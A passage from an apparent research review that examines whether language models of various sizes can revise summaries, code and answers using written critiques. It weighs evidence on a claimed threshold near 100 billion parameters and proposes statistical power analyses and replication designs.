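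It is less clear that the models used the content of the critiques. In samples from the 52B model, the researchers found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers.

In the paper's printed example, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model gives the advice, critiques it sensibly, and then writes a revision that calls stealing unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The second revision is almost the same. In the third critique, the model says the response should point out that theft is illegal, which both revisions already do. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the last revision omits the point. After the first round, the critiques mostly lead the model to revisit a problem it has already fixed.

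Perhaps small models gained because writing a critique, even a poor one, put the idea of harm into the text they were continuing. Large models may not have needed this. An experiment with irrelevant critiques could have tested the explanation, and the New York group later ran a similar test with unrelated feedback on code. Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main experiments primarily because the critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

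### The 22B result

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested eight models, with 810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B parameters. They trained all eight with RLHF to be helpful in dialogue and saved versions of each at points between 50 and 1,000 training steps.

There were three tasks:

- BBQ is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that it can't be determined.
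- Winogender tests which pronoun a model uses for someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse. The researchers measured how closely the model's probability of a female pronoun tracked the real share of women in each occupation.
- In the third task, a law professor asks whether to admit a student with certain grades and test scores. The researchers changed only the student's race and compared the probabilities of a "yes".

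In the first condition, each model answered without special instructions. In the second, the prompt included a request such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". In the third, the model also wrote out how it might avoid bias before answering.

| Task | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias score; 0 means no bias) | At or near 0 until 22B, then up to about 0.20 | Lower in the larger models; about 43% lower at 175B |
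| Winogender (correlation with job statistics) | About 0.6 at every size | Lower, but only at 22B and above |
| Admissions (gap between Black and white students) | Near 0 below 52B; about 15 points against Black students at 52B | Near 0 below 52B; about 5 points in favor of Black students at 52B |

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to correct bias emerges at 22 billion parameters. They suggested that models of this size are better at following instructions and understanding concepts such as stereotyping. But only the Winogender results are clear evidence of a change at this size. On BBQ, the smaller models had almost no measured bias, so the instruction could not have improved their scores much.

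A small model can have a bias score near zero and still answer badly. Suppose a model names one of the two people in 60 of 100 questions that have no definite answer. If 30 of those answers fit the stereotype and 30 go against it, the bias score is zero, although the model got 60 questions wrong. This is probably close to what happened, because the smaller models were less accurate on these questions. The admissions task has the same problem, and its two conditions differ only at 52B.

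On Winogender, by contrast, all eight models started with a similar bias, and the instruction reduced it only in the three largest. When the 175B model also reasoned about the instruction first, the correlation fell almost to zero. Asking the model to match the job statistics instead raised the correlation nearly to one. The result therefore seems to reflect instruction-following in general, whether or not the instructions make the answer fairer.

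### How much was due to training?

The amount of RLHF training strongly affected results on some tasks. On BBQ, more training reduced bias in the 175B model, especially when the prompt contained the instruction. In the admissions task, the 175B model with the instruction favored white students by 15 percentage points after 50 steps of training and Black students by 10 points after 1,000 steps. A researcher who tested only one stage of training could therefore have reached a very different conclusion about what a 175B model does. On Winogender, more training had no clear effect at any model size.

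RLHF can also affect small and large models differently. In the earlier paper by Bai and colleagues, RLHF lowered small models' scores on a range of standard language tests, while the 13B and 52B models improved when the prompts contained no solved examples. Part of any size effect among RLHF models may therefore come from how much the training helps or harms models of each size.

Later work found that much smaller models could reduce bias when instructed to. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters on Winogender and parts of BBQ. The instruction helped every model from 3.8B up, so they put the threshold at 3.8B. The 3.8B model, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat the 70B version of Llama 2 on BBQ, and they attributed much of this to Phi-3's safety training.

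The 3.8B figure is approximate. The next smaller model had 1B parameters and came from a different family, so the two models differ in training as well as size. Liu and colleagues also scored the answers differently from Anthropic. Still, on Winogender the instruction helped their 7B and 13B models but not Anthropic's 6.4B and 13B models. The size at which this ability appears evidently depends on the models and the test.

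### An instruction is not a critique

In Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, the model received the instruction before it answered, so it had no draft to critique or fix, although the term "self-correction" suggests one. The instruction was worded the same way for every question in a task. The closest thing to a critique was the reasoning step, in which the model considered how to avoid bias before answering.

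Using a critique to improve a summary is harder than becoming less biased on BBQ, which a model could do just by choosing "can't be determined" more often. In the Mother's Day example from the 2022 pilot, the model had to find two missing points in the post and fit them into a summary that was otherwise mostly correct.

Experiments in which small models critique their own answers have had mixed results. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tried a version of Anthropic's procedure on four models of 7B to 9B parameters, using 90 harmful requests. They first altered the models to stop them from refusing. Critique and revision greatly reduced harmful answers in two models based on Llama 3.1, but much less in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which often failed to detect the harm. Some critiques even contained suggestions for improving the harmful answer.

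The differences may partly come from the alteration itself, which lowered scores on other tests more for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Chacón Menke and Tan also didn't test direct revisions, and they told the model in the rewrite prompt to refuse if the question was harmful, so the Llama models might have done just as well without a critique.

Fine-tuning on such revisions can cause further problems. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports a 40% improvement in harmlessness for an 8B Llama 3 model, but a 9% drop in helpfulness. The model also showed signs of collapse, which the paper attributes to revisions that were too poor to learn from.

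### What this means for a threshold near 100 billion

These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that models need about 100B parameters to use written guidance. Anthropic's smaller models wrote less harmful revisions with critiques than without, and its 22B model followed an instruction that its 13B model did not. The Winogender result also shows that a gap between the model sizes tested can easily mislead. If the researchers had tested only the 1.6B, 6.4B and 175B models, which are close in size to Babbage, Curie and Davinci, they would have seen an effect only in the largest model.

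But these experiments can't show whether a 22B or 52B GPT-3 model would have improved its summaries. A model can make an answer harmless by throwing most of it away, and the same polite refusal will do for many different requests. In *Constitutional AI*, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. A model revising a summary has to keep what is right and often find a missing fact in the source text.

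Another difference is that Anthropic's models had been trained on people's comparisons to be helpful in dialogue, unlike the FeedME models or the five models that OpenAI fine-tuned to critique and revise. And a preference model that probably gives evasive answers higher scores is a poor substitute for people who compare two summaries of the same text.

The much later experiments by Yang and colleagues did include summaries and a control without critiques, but used no model larger than 32B. The gains they found with a 0.6B critic are averages over several sizes of writer or reviser, so they don't show whether the smallest revisers benefited. When the 32B model wrote both the first output and the critique, revision made the output worse in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size.

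## Smaller models trained to revise from written feedback

The small GPT-3 models that failed the word-deletion test hadn't been specially trained to make corrections, so their scores don't show whether models of that size could learn to. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb et al., December 2022) trained models with 3 and 11 billion parameters to correct news summaries. They did this much better when given a person's written feedback.

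### Correcting factual errors in news summaries

The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries. A summarization model called PEGASUS summarized them, often adding facts that weren't in the article. Liu and colleagues paid crowd workers to check 2,561 of these summaries, and the workers found factual errors in 1,821 (71%). For each faulty summary, a worker explained the error, wrote instructions for fixing it, and fixed it with as few changes as possible. The researchers called the dataset DeFacto.

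In one example, the article is about claims that the BBC faked a scene of snakes chasing an iguana. The summary places the scene in the series Planet Earth II. The worker explains that the article doesn't mention Planet Earth II and instructs the model to remove it.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 701 of the faulty summaries and tested them on 779 others. T5-3B and T0-3B have about 3B parameters, and T0pp has 11B. The two T0 models are versions of T5 further trained to follow instructions. As a control, the researchers also trained each model to correct summaries using the article but no feedback. This control is demanding because each model had been trained on 701 corrections and every summary it received contained an error.

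The scores include ROUGE-1, which here measures word overlap with the worker's corrected summary, and DAE, an automatic estimate from 0 to 1 of how well the article supports the summary. The uncorrected summaries scored 76.0 on ROUGE-1 and 0.704 on DAE, and the workers' corrected versions scored 0.905 on DAE.

| What the model got besides the summary | T5-3B: ROUGE-1 | T5-3B: DAE | T0-3B: ROUGE-1 | T0-3B: DAE | T0pp (11B): ROUGE-1 | T0pp (11B): DAE |
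|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, no feedback | 76.0 | 0.784 | 76.1 | 0.821 | 77.0 | 0.835 |
| Article and explanation | 79.1 | 0.877 | 79.9 | 0.902 | 81.8 | 0.899 |
| Article and instructions | 86.4 | 0.876 | 88.4 | 0.894 | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| Article and both | 87.0 | 0.865 | 88.7 | 0.899 | 89.2 | 0.911 |
| Instructions, no article | 87.6 | 0.844 | 87.3 | 0.852 | 87.5 | 0.857 |

Instructions raised T0pp's DAE score by 0.069 compared with the control. The paper gives no standard errors, but for scores between 0 and 1 on 779 summaries, the standard error of this difference can't be much more than 0.017 if the two results are independent. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of summaries. The two 3B models gained slightly more, 0.073 and 0.092, so there is no sign that the smaller models were worse at using the feedback.

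The explanations are closer to an ordinary critique than the instructions are, because they identify the problem and leave the solution to the model. They raised DAE about as much as the instructions did but raised ROUGE-1 much less. One would expect this if the models often fixed the error differently from the worker, for example by correcting a wrong name that the worker had deleted.

The last row of the table shows how simple many of these edits were. Given the instructions but no article, the models came almost as close to the workers' versions as they did when given both. Removing "Planet Earth II" from a sentence is much like removing "jerk" from one, and it doesn't require reading the article. The article did help the models get their facts right, as the DAE scores show.

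Crowd workers also judged 100 summaries that T0pp had corrected using the article and instructions. By majority vote, 97% were more factually consistent than the originals and 91% followed the instructions. The researchers didn't run this check on the 3B models or on the control.

These corrections were easier than the revisions in the New York experiments. Most of the New York critiques asked for missing information, whereas DeFacto's workers mostly asked the model to remove or replace something. A model can make a summary more factual by shortening it, and the workers shortened the summaries somewhat, from an average of about 1/18 of the article's length to 1/21. So DeFacto shows that a 3B model can learn to follow written feedback on a summary, but not that it can find a missing fact and add it.

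### The same task with model-written feedback

OpenAI's small models failed to improve their summaries despite having far more refinement training than DeFacto's editors. However, they worked from their own critiques instead of human ones.

Liu and colleagues trained a second copy of T0pp to write the instructions. With these, the editor's DAE score was 0.859, compared with 0.835 without feedback and 0.904 with human instructions, so the model's instructions gave about a third of the improvement that human ones did. But ROUGE-1 was slightly lower than without feedback. Crowd workers judged 100 of the model's instructions and found 39% useful for fixing the errors and another 31% partly useful.

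Unlike OpenAI's small models, DeFacto's editing models improved on the original summaries even without feedback. But those summaries were one sentence long and always contained an error, while OpenAI's answers were usually several sentences long. OpenAI's smallest models may also have had far fewer than 3B parameters.

### Training on 701 examples or prompting with ten

Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, prompting it without solved examples. Given the article and human instructions, it reached a DAE score of 0.910, slightly above T0pp's. But its ROUGE-1 score was 72.2, lower than that of the uncorrected summaries, because it changed too much. Without instructions, its summaries differed even more from the workers' versions and scored 36.8.

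Most of this problem disappeared when the prompt included ten examples. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline*, gave ChatGPT the same DeFacto articles, summaries and human instructions, and compared it with the trained T0pp:

| Editor | ROUGE-1 | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0pp (11B), trained on 701 examples | 88.7 | 0.904 | 2.470 |
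| ChatGPT, with ten examples in the prompt | 88.5 | 0.884 | 2.568 |

ChatGPT did better on QAFactEval, another automatic measure of factual consistency, and T0pp did better on DAE, so the two were about equally good. Xiao and colleagues gave ChatGPT's size as 175B parameters, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

This suggests that a large model may need only a few examples to learn how to apply a correction, while a smaller one needs hundreds. Neither paper tested this directly, which would have required giving T0pp or a 3B model the same ten examples without further training.

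ChatGPT also did worse when a model wrote the instructions. Xiao and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model to write them, rewarding it for instructions that led to better edits, but ChatGPT's edits from these instructions scored only 0.803 on DAE. When ChatGPT wrote its own instructions, its edits scored 0.834 on DAE, but ROUGE-1 fell to 56.5.

### A 6.1B model from the New York group

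*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) first reported the New York group's test of relevant and unrelated feedback on code. The group repeated its claim about 175B models in the same year, but this test used CodeGen-Mono, which has 6.1B parameters. The researchers chose Python problems that the model had failed in all 30 attempts and had people write feedback on one failed program for each. With one solved example in the prompt, the model repaired 2.0% of the programs on the first try, compared with 0.4% when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it belonged to other programs. With ten tries, the figures were 13.8% and 4.0%. After fine-tuning on 44 human-written repairs, the model fixed 19% on the first try and 47% within ten. The researchers didn't test the fine-tuned model with unrelated feedback, so some of that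 gain could come from the model getting better at these problems in general. The fine-tuned model still did worse when the feedback covered several bugs.

### Trained revisers with 7 and 8 billion parameters

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer equivalent of the missing GPT-3 experiment. It compares how well Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4 revised summaries with and without critiques, again to correct factual errors. One test set had 267 short summaries of interviews, and the other had 272 longer summaries of texts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

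The method first uses MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, to flag sentences that the source doesn't support. A critic then explains what is wrong with each flagged sentence and suggests a fix, and a reviser makes the changes. In the control condition, MiniCheck still picks out the faulty summaries, but the reviser gets only a general request to remove any errors.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of each Llama model as critic and reviser, using critiques and revisions by GPT-4. The training set had 2,416 summaries, about half of them with errors. GPT-4 itself worked from prompts alone. These are the increases in the share of summaries that MiniCheck judged fully correct, in percentage points:

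| Model | Interviews, no critique | Interviews, critique | UltraChat, no critique | UltraChat, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 8.2 | 19.1 | 5.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 7.5 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 17.2 | 19.9 | 5.5 | 22.8 |

With critiques, both small models did about as well as GPT-4. On the interviews, the small models gained far more from the critiques than GPT-4 did, because GPT-4 could fix many of the errors on its own.

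MiniCheck also chose what to revise, so it is not an independent judge. When GPT-4 compared the revised interview summaries with the originals, the critiques made a smaller difference. They raised Llama 3's win rate from 53.5% to 58% and Llama 2's from 52.5% to 54%, while GPT-4's stayed at about 60%. By GPT-4's ratings, Llama 2 with critiques improved 7% of the UltraChat summaries and made 9% worse. GPT-4 may also have slightly favored the Llama models' revisions, because those models had learned from GPT-4's revisions.

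Wadhwa and colleagues then separated the effect of training the reviser from that of training the critic. They gave the same trained critic's comments to each Llama reviser before and after fine-tuning. These are GPT-4's verdicts on the interview summaries:

| Reviser | Better than the original | Worse than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 8% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 13% | 4% |
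| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 17% | 1% |

("Untrained" means not specifically trained to revise; both models were already chat models.) Llama 2's revisions did more harm than good until fine-tuning made them moderately useful, while Llama 3 hardly needed fine-tuning. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference probably comes from Meta's training.

The researchers also checked whether 50 revisions by each model followed the critic's comments. GPT-4 incorporated 92% of the comments, compared with 96% for the trained Llama 3 and 69% for the trained Llama 2. The 175B model in the 2023 New York study addressed the main point of a critique only about half the time. But those critiques often didn't say how to fix the problem, whereas each comment here quoted the faulty words and proposed a replacement.

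### Adding missing information

In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) also asked a small model to add missing facts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a document, a summary and an automatic evaluator's list of the summary's problems. The list included factually wrong sentences, missing key facts and unimportant sentences.

The researchers compared the ordinary Llama model, working from a prompt, with a copy that they had fine-tuned on 7,700 examples of a 32B model reasoning through such feedback. The fine-tuned copy learned to question the feedback as well as follow it. Three postgraduate students then scored a sample of the results:

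| Summaries | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4 | 42.8 | 80.6 |
| Revised by the prompted 8B model | 84.5 | 52.0 | 81.1 |
| Revised by the fine-tuned 8B model | 87.3 | 54.2 | 88.7 |

Faithfulness is the percentage of sentences without factual errors, completeness is the percentage of key facts that the summary includes, and conciseness is the percentage of sentences that contain a key fact. The prompted model raised completeness by nine points, so an 8B model from 2024 could add missing facts without special training. The feedback stated each missing fact, so the model didn't have to find them.

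The study doesn't report revisions without feedback, but it partly makes up for this by comparing different kinds of feedback. The researchers gave the prompted model one kind at a time and scored the results automatically. Feedback about missing facts raised completeness from 46.4% to 62.0%, while feedback about errors or unnecessary sentences lowered it slightly. When a 70B evaluator listed the missing facts instead of an 8B one, completeness rose to 66.2%. The reviser was the same each time, so better feedback led to better summaries. Some of the first gain may come from the prompt, which also told the model which kind of problem to think about.

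Fine-tuning doesn't always help. When Yun and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 examples that simply accepted the feedback, its overall score was 1.7 points lower than the prompted model's with the better feedback and 0.6 points lower with the worse.

### Can a critique make a small model's revision worse?

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, did include a control without critiques. Their revisers were five Llama chat models with between 7B and 70B parameters, none of them specially trained to revise. Each model revised its own summaries, with critiques from various models or with none, and GPT-4 compared the results with the originals. These are average win rates over all five revisers:

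| Source of the critique | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% |
| UltraCM, a 13B critic | 72.6% |
| UltraCM after further training | 89.6% |

The further training rewarded UltraCM for critiques that led to better revisions. After that training, its critiques raised the win rate by 12 points compared with using no critique, while critiques from Llama 2 7B lowered it by 14.

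The averages don't show whether the 7B and 70B revisers improved by different amounts, so the smallest may have gained much less than the others. The improvement also looks smaller on GPT-4's ten-point quality scale, where the average was 7.46 without critiques and 7.66 with critiques from the retrained UltraCM.

### Newer small models without revision training

These results come from other models, so they don't change how the small GPT-3 models did on the word-deletion test. But newer models of about Curie's size can use written feedback without special training, although larger ones often use it better.

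In *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 34 models answered 1,000 questions, including law essays and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist, and the model then revised its answer using a list of the items it had missed. By the fifth version, most commercial models and most open models with at least 70B parameters scored above 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the smaller open models "cannot perform" this kind of revision. Without feedback, most models, including the largest, barely improved.

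Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested 19 models on tasks that resemble word deletion more closely. A model had to write a text of an exact length, for example, or put certain words in certain places. After each attempt, a program told it exactly what was still wrong, and it had up to eight revisions to get everything right. These are some of the average success rates:

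| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% |

Within the Qwen3 family, success rose steadily with size. But Llama 3.1 8B beat every Qwen3 model in the table and did slightly better overall than Llama 3.1 70B, though the 70B model was better at hitting an exact length. Some of these successes were first drafts that needed no revision. To rule out differences in the first drafts, Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, a model of similar size from another developer, revise the same drafts, all written by GLM-4 9B. Llama 3.1 8B ended with a correct text 85.4% of the time, and GLM-4 9B only 8.3%.

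They also compared two 8B models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, before and after instruction training by asking them to lengthen or shorten a text by a given number of words. Before the training, both models often left the length almost unchanged when they should have cut words. After it, Llama 3.1 mostly stopped doing this. Qwen3 became less likely to move further from the target length, but more likely to keep the length exactly the same.

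## What the experiments can and cannot say about 100 billion parameters

No one has published scores for GPT-3 models of several known sizes revising summaries with and without critiques. The main experiments each cover part of that comparison:

| Task | Sizes tested | Who wrote the critiques | Reviser | Judge | Sample | Control without critiques | Result by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
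| Word deletion, New York | About 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B | A program | Prompted | Exact match | 1,350 items (inferred) | No | About 1%, 1%, 9% and 39% correct in 2022 |
| Reddit summaries, New York, 2022 | 175B | Two researchers | Prompted | Two other researchers | 100 posts | Yes | Only one size |
| Reddit summaries, New York, 2023 | 175B | Hired annotators | Prompted | Human evaluators | 500 posts | Yes | Only one size |
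| Topic-based summaries, OpenAI | Five models, sizes not given | The model itself | Trained | Paid labelers | Not stated | Yes | Only stronger models improved, with or without critiques |
| Harmful answers, Anthropic | Up to 52B | The model itself | Prompted | 52B preference model | Not stated | Yes | Critiques helped smaller models more |
| News summaries, DeFacto | 3B and 11B | Crowd workers | Trained | Automatic scores | 779 summaries | Yes | Feedback helped at both sizes |
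| Interview summaries, Wadhwa and colleagues | 7B, 8B and GPT-4 | Models | Small ones trained, GPT-4 prompted | MiniCheck and GPT-4 | 267 summaries | Yes | With critiques, small models came close to GPT-4 |

Only the word-deletion test used models known to be smaller than 100 billion parameters and models known to be larger, and it didn't involve summaries. Some of the experiments on summaries used only 175B models, and others used models of undisclosed size. The rest used models with no more than 11B parameters, in one case alongside GPT-4, whose size OpenAI hasn't published.

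### Where a threshold could be

If the word-deletion scores reflect a threshold, the threshold could be anywhere between 6.7B and 175B parameters, a 26-fold range. Narrowing that range would require testing models of intermediate size, and testing more sentences wouldn't help.

The scores also fit a gradual improvement, since exact match can make one look like a jump. Suppose the odds of a correct answer rise smoothly with size between Curie and Davinci. One simple curve through their 2022 scores is

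$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.35 + 0.577 \ln\frac{N}{6.7}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The "threshold" then depends on the score that counts as being able to use feedback:

| Score required | Size at which the curve reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9B |
| 20% | 36B |
| 30% | 91B |

Scheurer and colleagues required only a "non-negligible" score, which could mean any of these. On this curve, a 100B model would get about 31% of the items right, with no sudden change at that size. The curve is only an illustration, and a sudden jump at 12B or 170B would fit the data equally well.

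Even if there was a sharp jump, 100 billion parameters is a poor guess for where it happened. If the jump is equally likely to fall in each doubling of size between 6.7B and 175B, it has only a 17% chance of being above 100B and a 50% chance of being below 34B.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ranked their models by loss, so a threshold in their results could not be stated as a number of parameters. They also wrote that they had "no strong reason" to think the tendency of larger models to critique themselves better was fundamental, partly because the results were less clear on their synthetic tasks, such as addition and alphabetizing. That caution is about writing critiques, but it is relevant to the refinement experiment, which depended on the models' own critiques.

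Anthropic tested models inside the 26-fold gap in model size. On one bias test, the ability to follow an instruction appeared at 22B parameters, but that test didn't involve critiques or summaries.

### How the claim changed from paper to paper

In their 2022 abstract, Scheurer and colleagues attributed the claim about 175B models to "synthetic experiments", meaning word deletion. They left that detail out of the 2023 abstract, writing that their experiments, which by then included a large study of summaries, "demonstrate that large language models accurately incorporate feedback". A reader could easily conclude that they had compared model sizes on summaries.

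According to the same paper, the 2022 work showed that "large LMs can refine outputs with language feedback". In the 2024 journal version, Scheurer and colleagues made almost the same claim about "LLMs", a term they also used for their 6.1B code model. The claim about size therefore changed from a specific number to "large LMs", and then to "LLMs", which covers nearly every model in use.

The 2023 paper also mentions the DeFacto study, among others, as a way to improve on its method. The editing models in that study had only 3B and 11B parameters. This contradicts the broader claim that only models above 100 billion parameters can revise from feedback, but not the word-deletion result, which was about GPT-3 models working from a prompt.

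OpenAI's researchers cited the 2022 paper too, as an example of using people's written feedback to improve summaries. They didn't repeat the 175B figure, and they based their statement about small models on their own experiment. The two groups had discussed the work, according to the acknowledgments, so similar language in the two papers is not surprising.

Akyürek and colleagues went further and applied a size limit to real revision tasks. They gave a figure of 50 billion parameters without supporting it, and remarked informally that only the 175B GPT-3 model had worked for them.

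The size claims in these papers therefore give 175 billion parameters, 50 billion, or no number. "About 100 billion" is best understood as a loose rounding of 175 billion, the size of the one large model in the word-deletion test. The model that did best had over 100 billion parameters, but that number reflects which models OpenAI was selling. If OpenAI's largest model had had 60 billion parameters and passed the test, the same reasoning would have put the threshold at "about 60 billion".

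### How many comparisons would be enough?

The summary experiments were also too small to measure a modest benefit from critiques reliably, even at a single model size. Suppose direct refinements beat the first summaries 60% of the time and critique-conditioned ones 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

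comparisons in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With win rates closer to 50%, the number rises to about 1,560, so 1,500 is a reasonable round figure.

This is how the New York studies compare:

| Comparisons per condition | Where the researchers used about this many | Chance of detecting a 5-point difference | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
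|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fine-tuned models in the 2022 pilot | 11% | 19 points |
| 200 | Refinements in the pilot (inferred) | 18% | 14 points |
| 500 | Refinements in 2023 | 37% | 9 points |
| 1,500 | Neither study | 81% | 5 points |

The 2023 gap of 4.5 points was therefore about half the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they do detect, because only a large difference stands out from the noise. This may partly explain why the gap was about ten points in the pilot and less than half that in the larger study.

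These calculations treat the two conditions as independent samples. If the two results on each post had a correlation of 0.5, about half as many posts would be enough, which is still more than 700.

Researchers need considerably more data to show that critiques help a large model more than they help a small one, because they have to measure four win rates, one for each model with critiques and one for each without. If critiques add five points to the large model's win rate and nothing to the small one's, researchers would need roughly 3,000 comparisons in each of the four conditions, or 12,000 in total. Annotators in the 2023 study took 62 seconds to compare two summaries, so 12,000 comparisons would take about 200 hours.

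A cheaper design would have judges directly compare two refinements of each post, one written with a critique and one without. If the version with the critique won 55% of the time for the large model and 50% for the small one, about 1,560 posts per model would be enough to detect the difference. Judging both models would take about 3,100 comparisons, or a little over 50 hours. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on annotations and evaluations in 2023, so this design would probably have been affordable.

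### Why might a small model fail?

To revise a summary well, a model has to understand the critique, find the relevant facts, write clearly and leave the good parts alone. A small model could fail at any of these, so even a large and reliable difference between small and large models wouldn't show that small ones can't use critiques.

The word-deletion test depends heavily on copying. A model can remove the right insult and still get no credit because it dropped one of the other nine. A simple control would have been to ask each model to repeat the sentence unchanged. If Curie could do that only 15% of the time, its 8.7% on the deletion task would look fairly good, and the problem would be copying. If it could do it 90% of the time, the problem would more likely be using the feedback. The New York papers report no such control.

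Following instructions is another separate skill. Instruction training didn't raise the word-deletion scores, which could mean that following instructions wasn't the obstacle, or that this training didn't help with this kind of prompt.

The main complication with summaries is that a model can improve a draft without using the critique. In the journal article's code experiments, Scheurer and colleagues examined 50 pieces of feedback that text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model, had written on faulty programs. Although every program was wrong, 14% of the feedback reported nothing to fix, and 8% was unrelated to the program. The model's corrected programs were still often right when its feedback was wrong. A strong model may be able to solve the problem without the feedback, in which case its success is little evidence of how well it uses critiques.

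OpenAI trained all five models on the same examples, which probably suited the larger models better. Saunders and colleagues had labelers critique and refine answers that came mostly from relatively capable models. When an answer was too poor to refine, labelers marked it for a complete rewrite. The small models therefore learned to revise fairly good drafts, but then had to revise their own, which were worse. The researchers acknowledged this imbalance for critiques and believed its effect was minimal. They didn't discuss it for refinements, where it could matter more because a bad draft takes more work to fix.

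The amount of training data can matter more than size, as it did for the reward models that Scheurer and colleagues trained in 2023. These are the models' accuracies on the validation posts, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model size | Training comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 100 | 53.4 ± 2.2% |
| 13B | 1,000 | 67.2 ± 2.1% |
| 13B | 5,000 | 73.4 ± 1.9% |
| 1.3B | 5,000 | 69.6 ± 2.0% |

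Going from 100 to 5,000 examples added 20 points, while a tenfold increase in size added about four. The kind of data also mattered. A 1.3B model OpenAI trained on about 64,000 older comparisons reached only 63.8% on these posts, though it also used a different training method. Comparing only the 1.3B model trained on 5,000 examples with the 13B model trained on 100 would make smaller models look much better. These results are for judging summaries, which is a different task from revising them.

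Training can also make up for a model's smaller size when the task is revision. In the 2024 article, the researchers had three models correct faulty programs using human feedback, then trained a separate copy of the same 6.1B code model on each set of corrections. The copy trained on corrections from a fine-tuned 6.1B model solved 36% of new problems on the first try. The copies trained on corrections from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 solved 34% and 32%. With 100 test problems, chance could easily explain those differences. So the small reviser, fine-tuned on 44 examples, was about as useful for this purpose as GPT-4 prompted with two examples.

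### Could someone repeat the experiments?

Outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models from its public service. OpenAI never sold access to the five models in its own study under names that would identify them. Saunders and colleagues warned that their setup "may be difficult to replicate" because it needs large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

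Much of the human data is public, however. The New York group released its Reddit summaries and critiques along with its code. Its 5,000 training posts would make a good test set for any model that hasn't trained on them, and they are enough for the 3,100 judgments in the cheaper design. OpenAI released its training and test data, including 1,823 test examples in which a person critiqued an answer and then improved it. As OpenAI describes it, the release doesn't include the labelers' verdicts on the models' refinements, so nobody can use it to recalculate the original results for each model.

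Open models could stand in for GPT-3. Meta's OPT series, from 2022, roughly matches the GPT-3 sizes and includes models with 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B and 175B parameters. The New York researchers already used two of the smaller ones as reward models. OPT came out before either group published its critiques, so its training data can't include them. Newer families such as Qwen3 are much better at following instructions, but they may have been trained on the released data, and the largest of the six Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues tested has only 32B parameters.

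A good replication would give every model the same first summaries and the same human critiques, so that differences in drafting and critiquing couldn't affect the result. Each model would revise each summary three times: with the critique written for that summary, with a critique written for another post, and with no critique. The mismatched critique would show whether the content matters or whether any critique prompts the model to make changes. Researchers could run this once with prompts alone and once after fine-tuning every model on OpenAI's refinement examples, to see how much of the size effect remains after training.

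They could even get a first answer without hiring judges. For each of OpenAI's 1,823 test examples, they could measure how much more probable the human refinement becomes when the model sees the critique:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln p(x_t \mid \text{text, answer, critique}) - \ln p(x_t \mid \text{text, answer})\Big]$$

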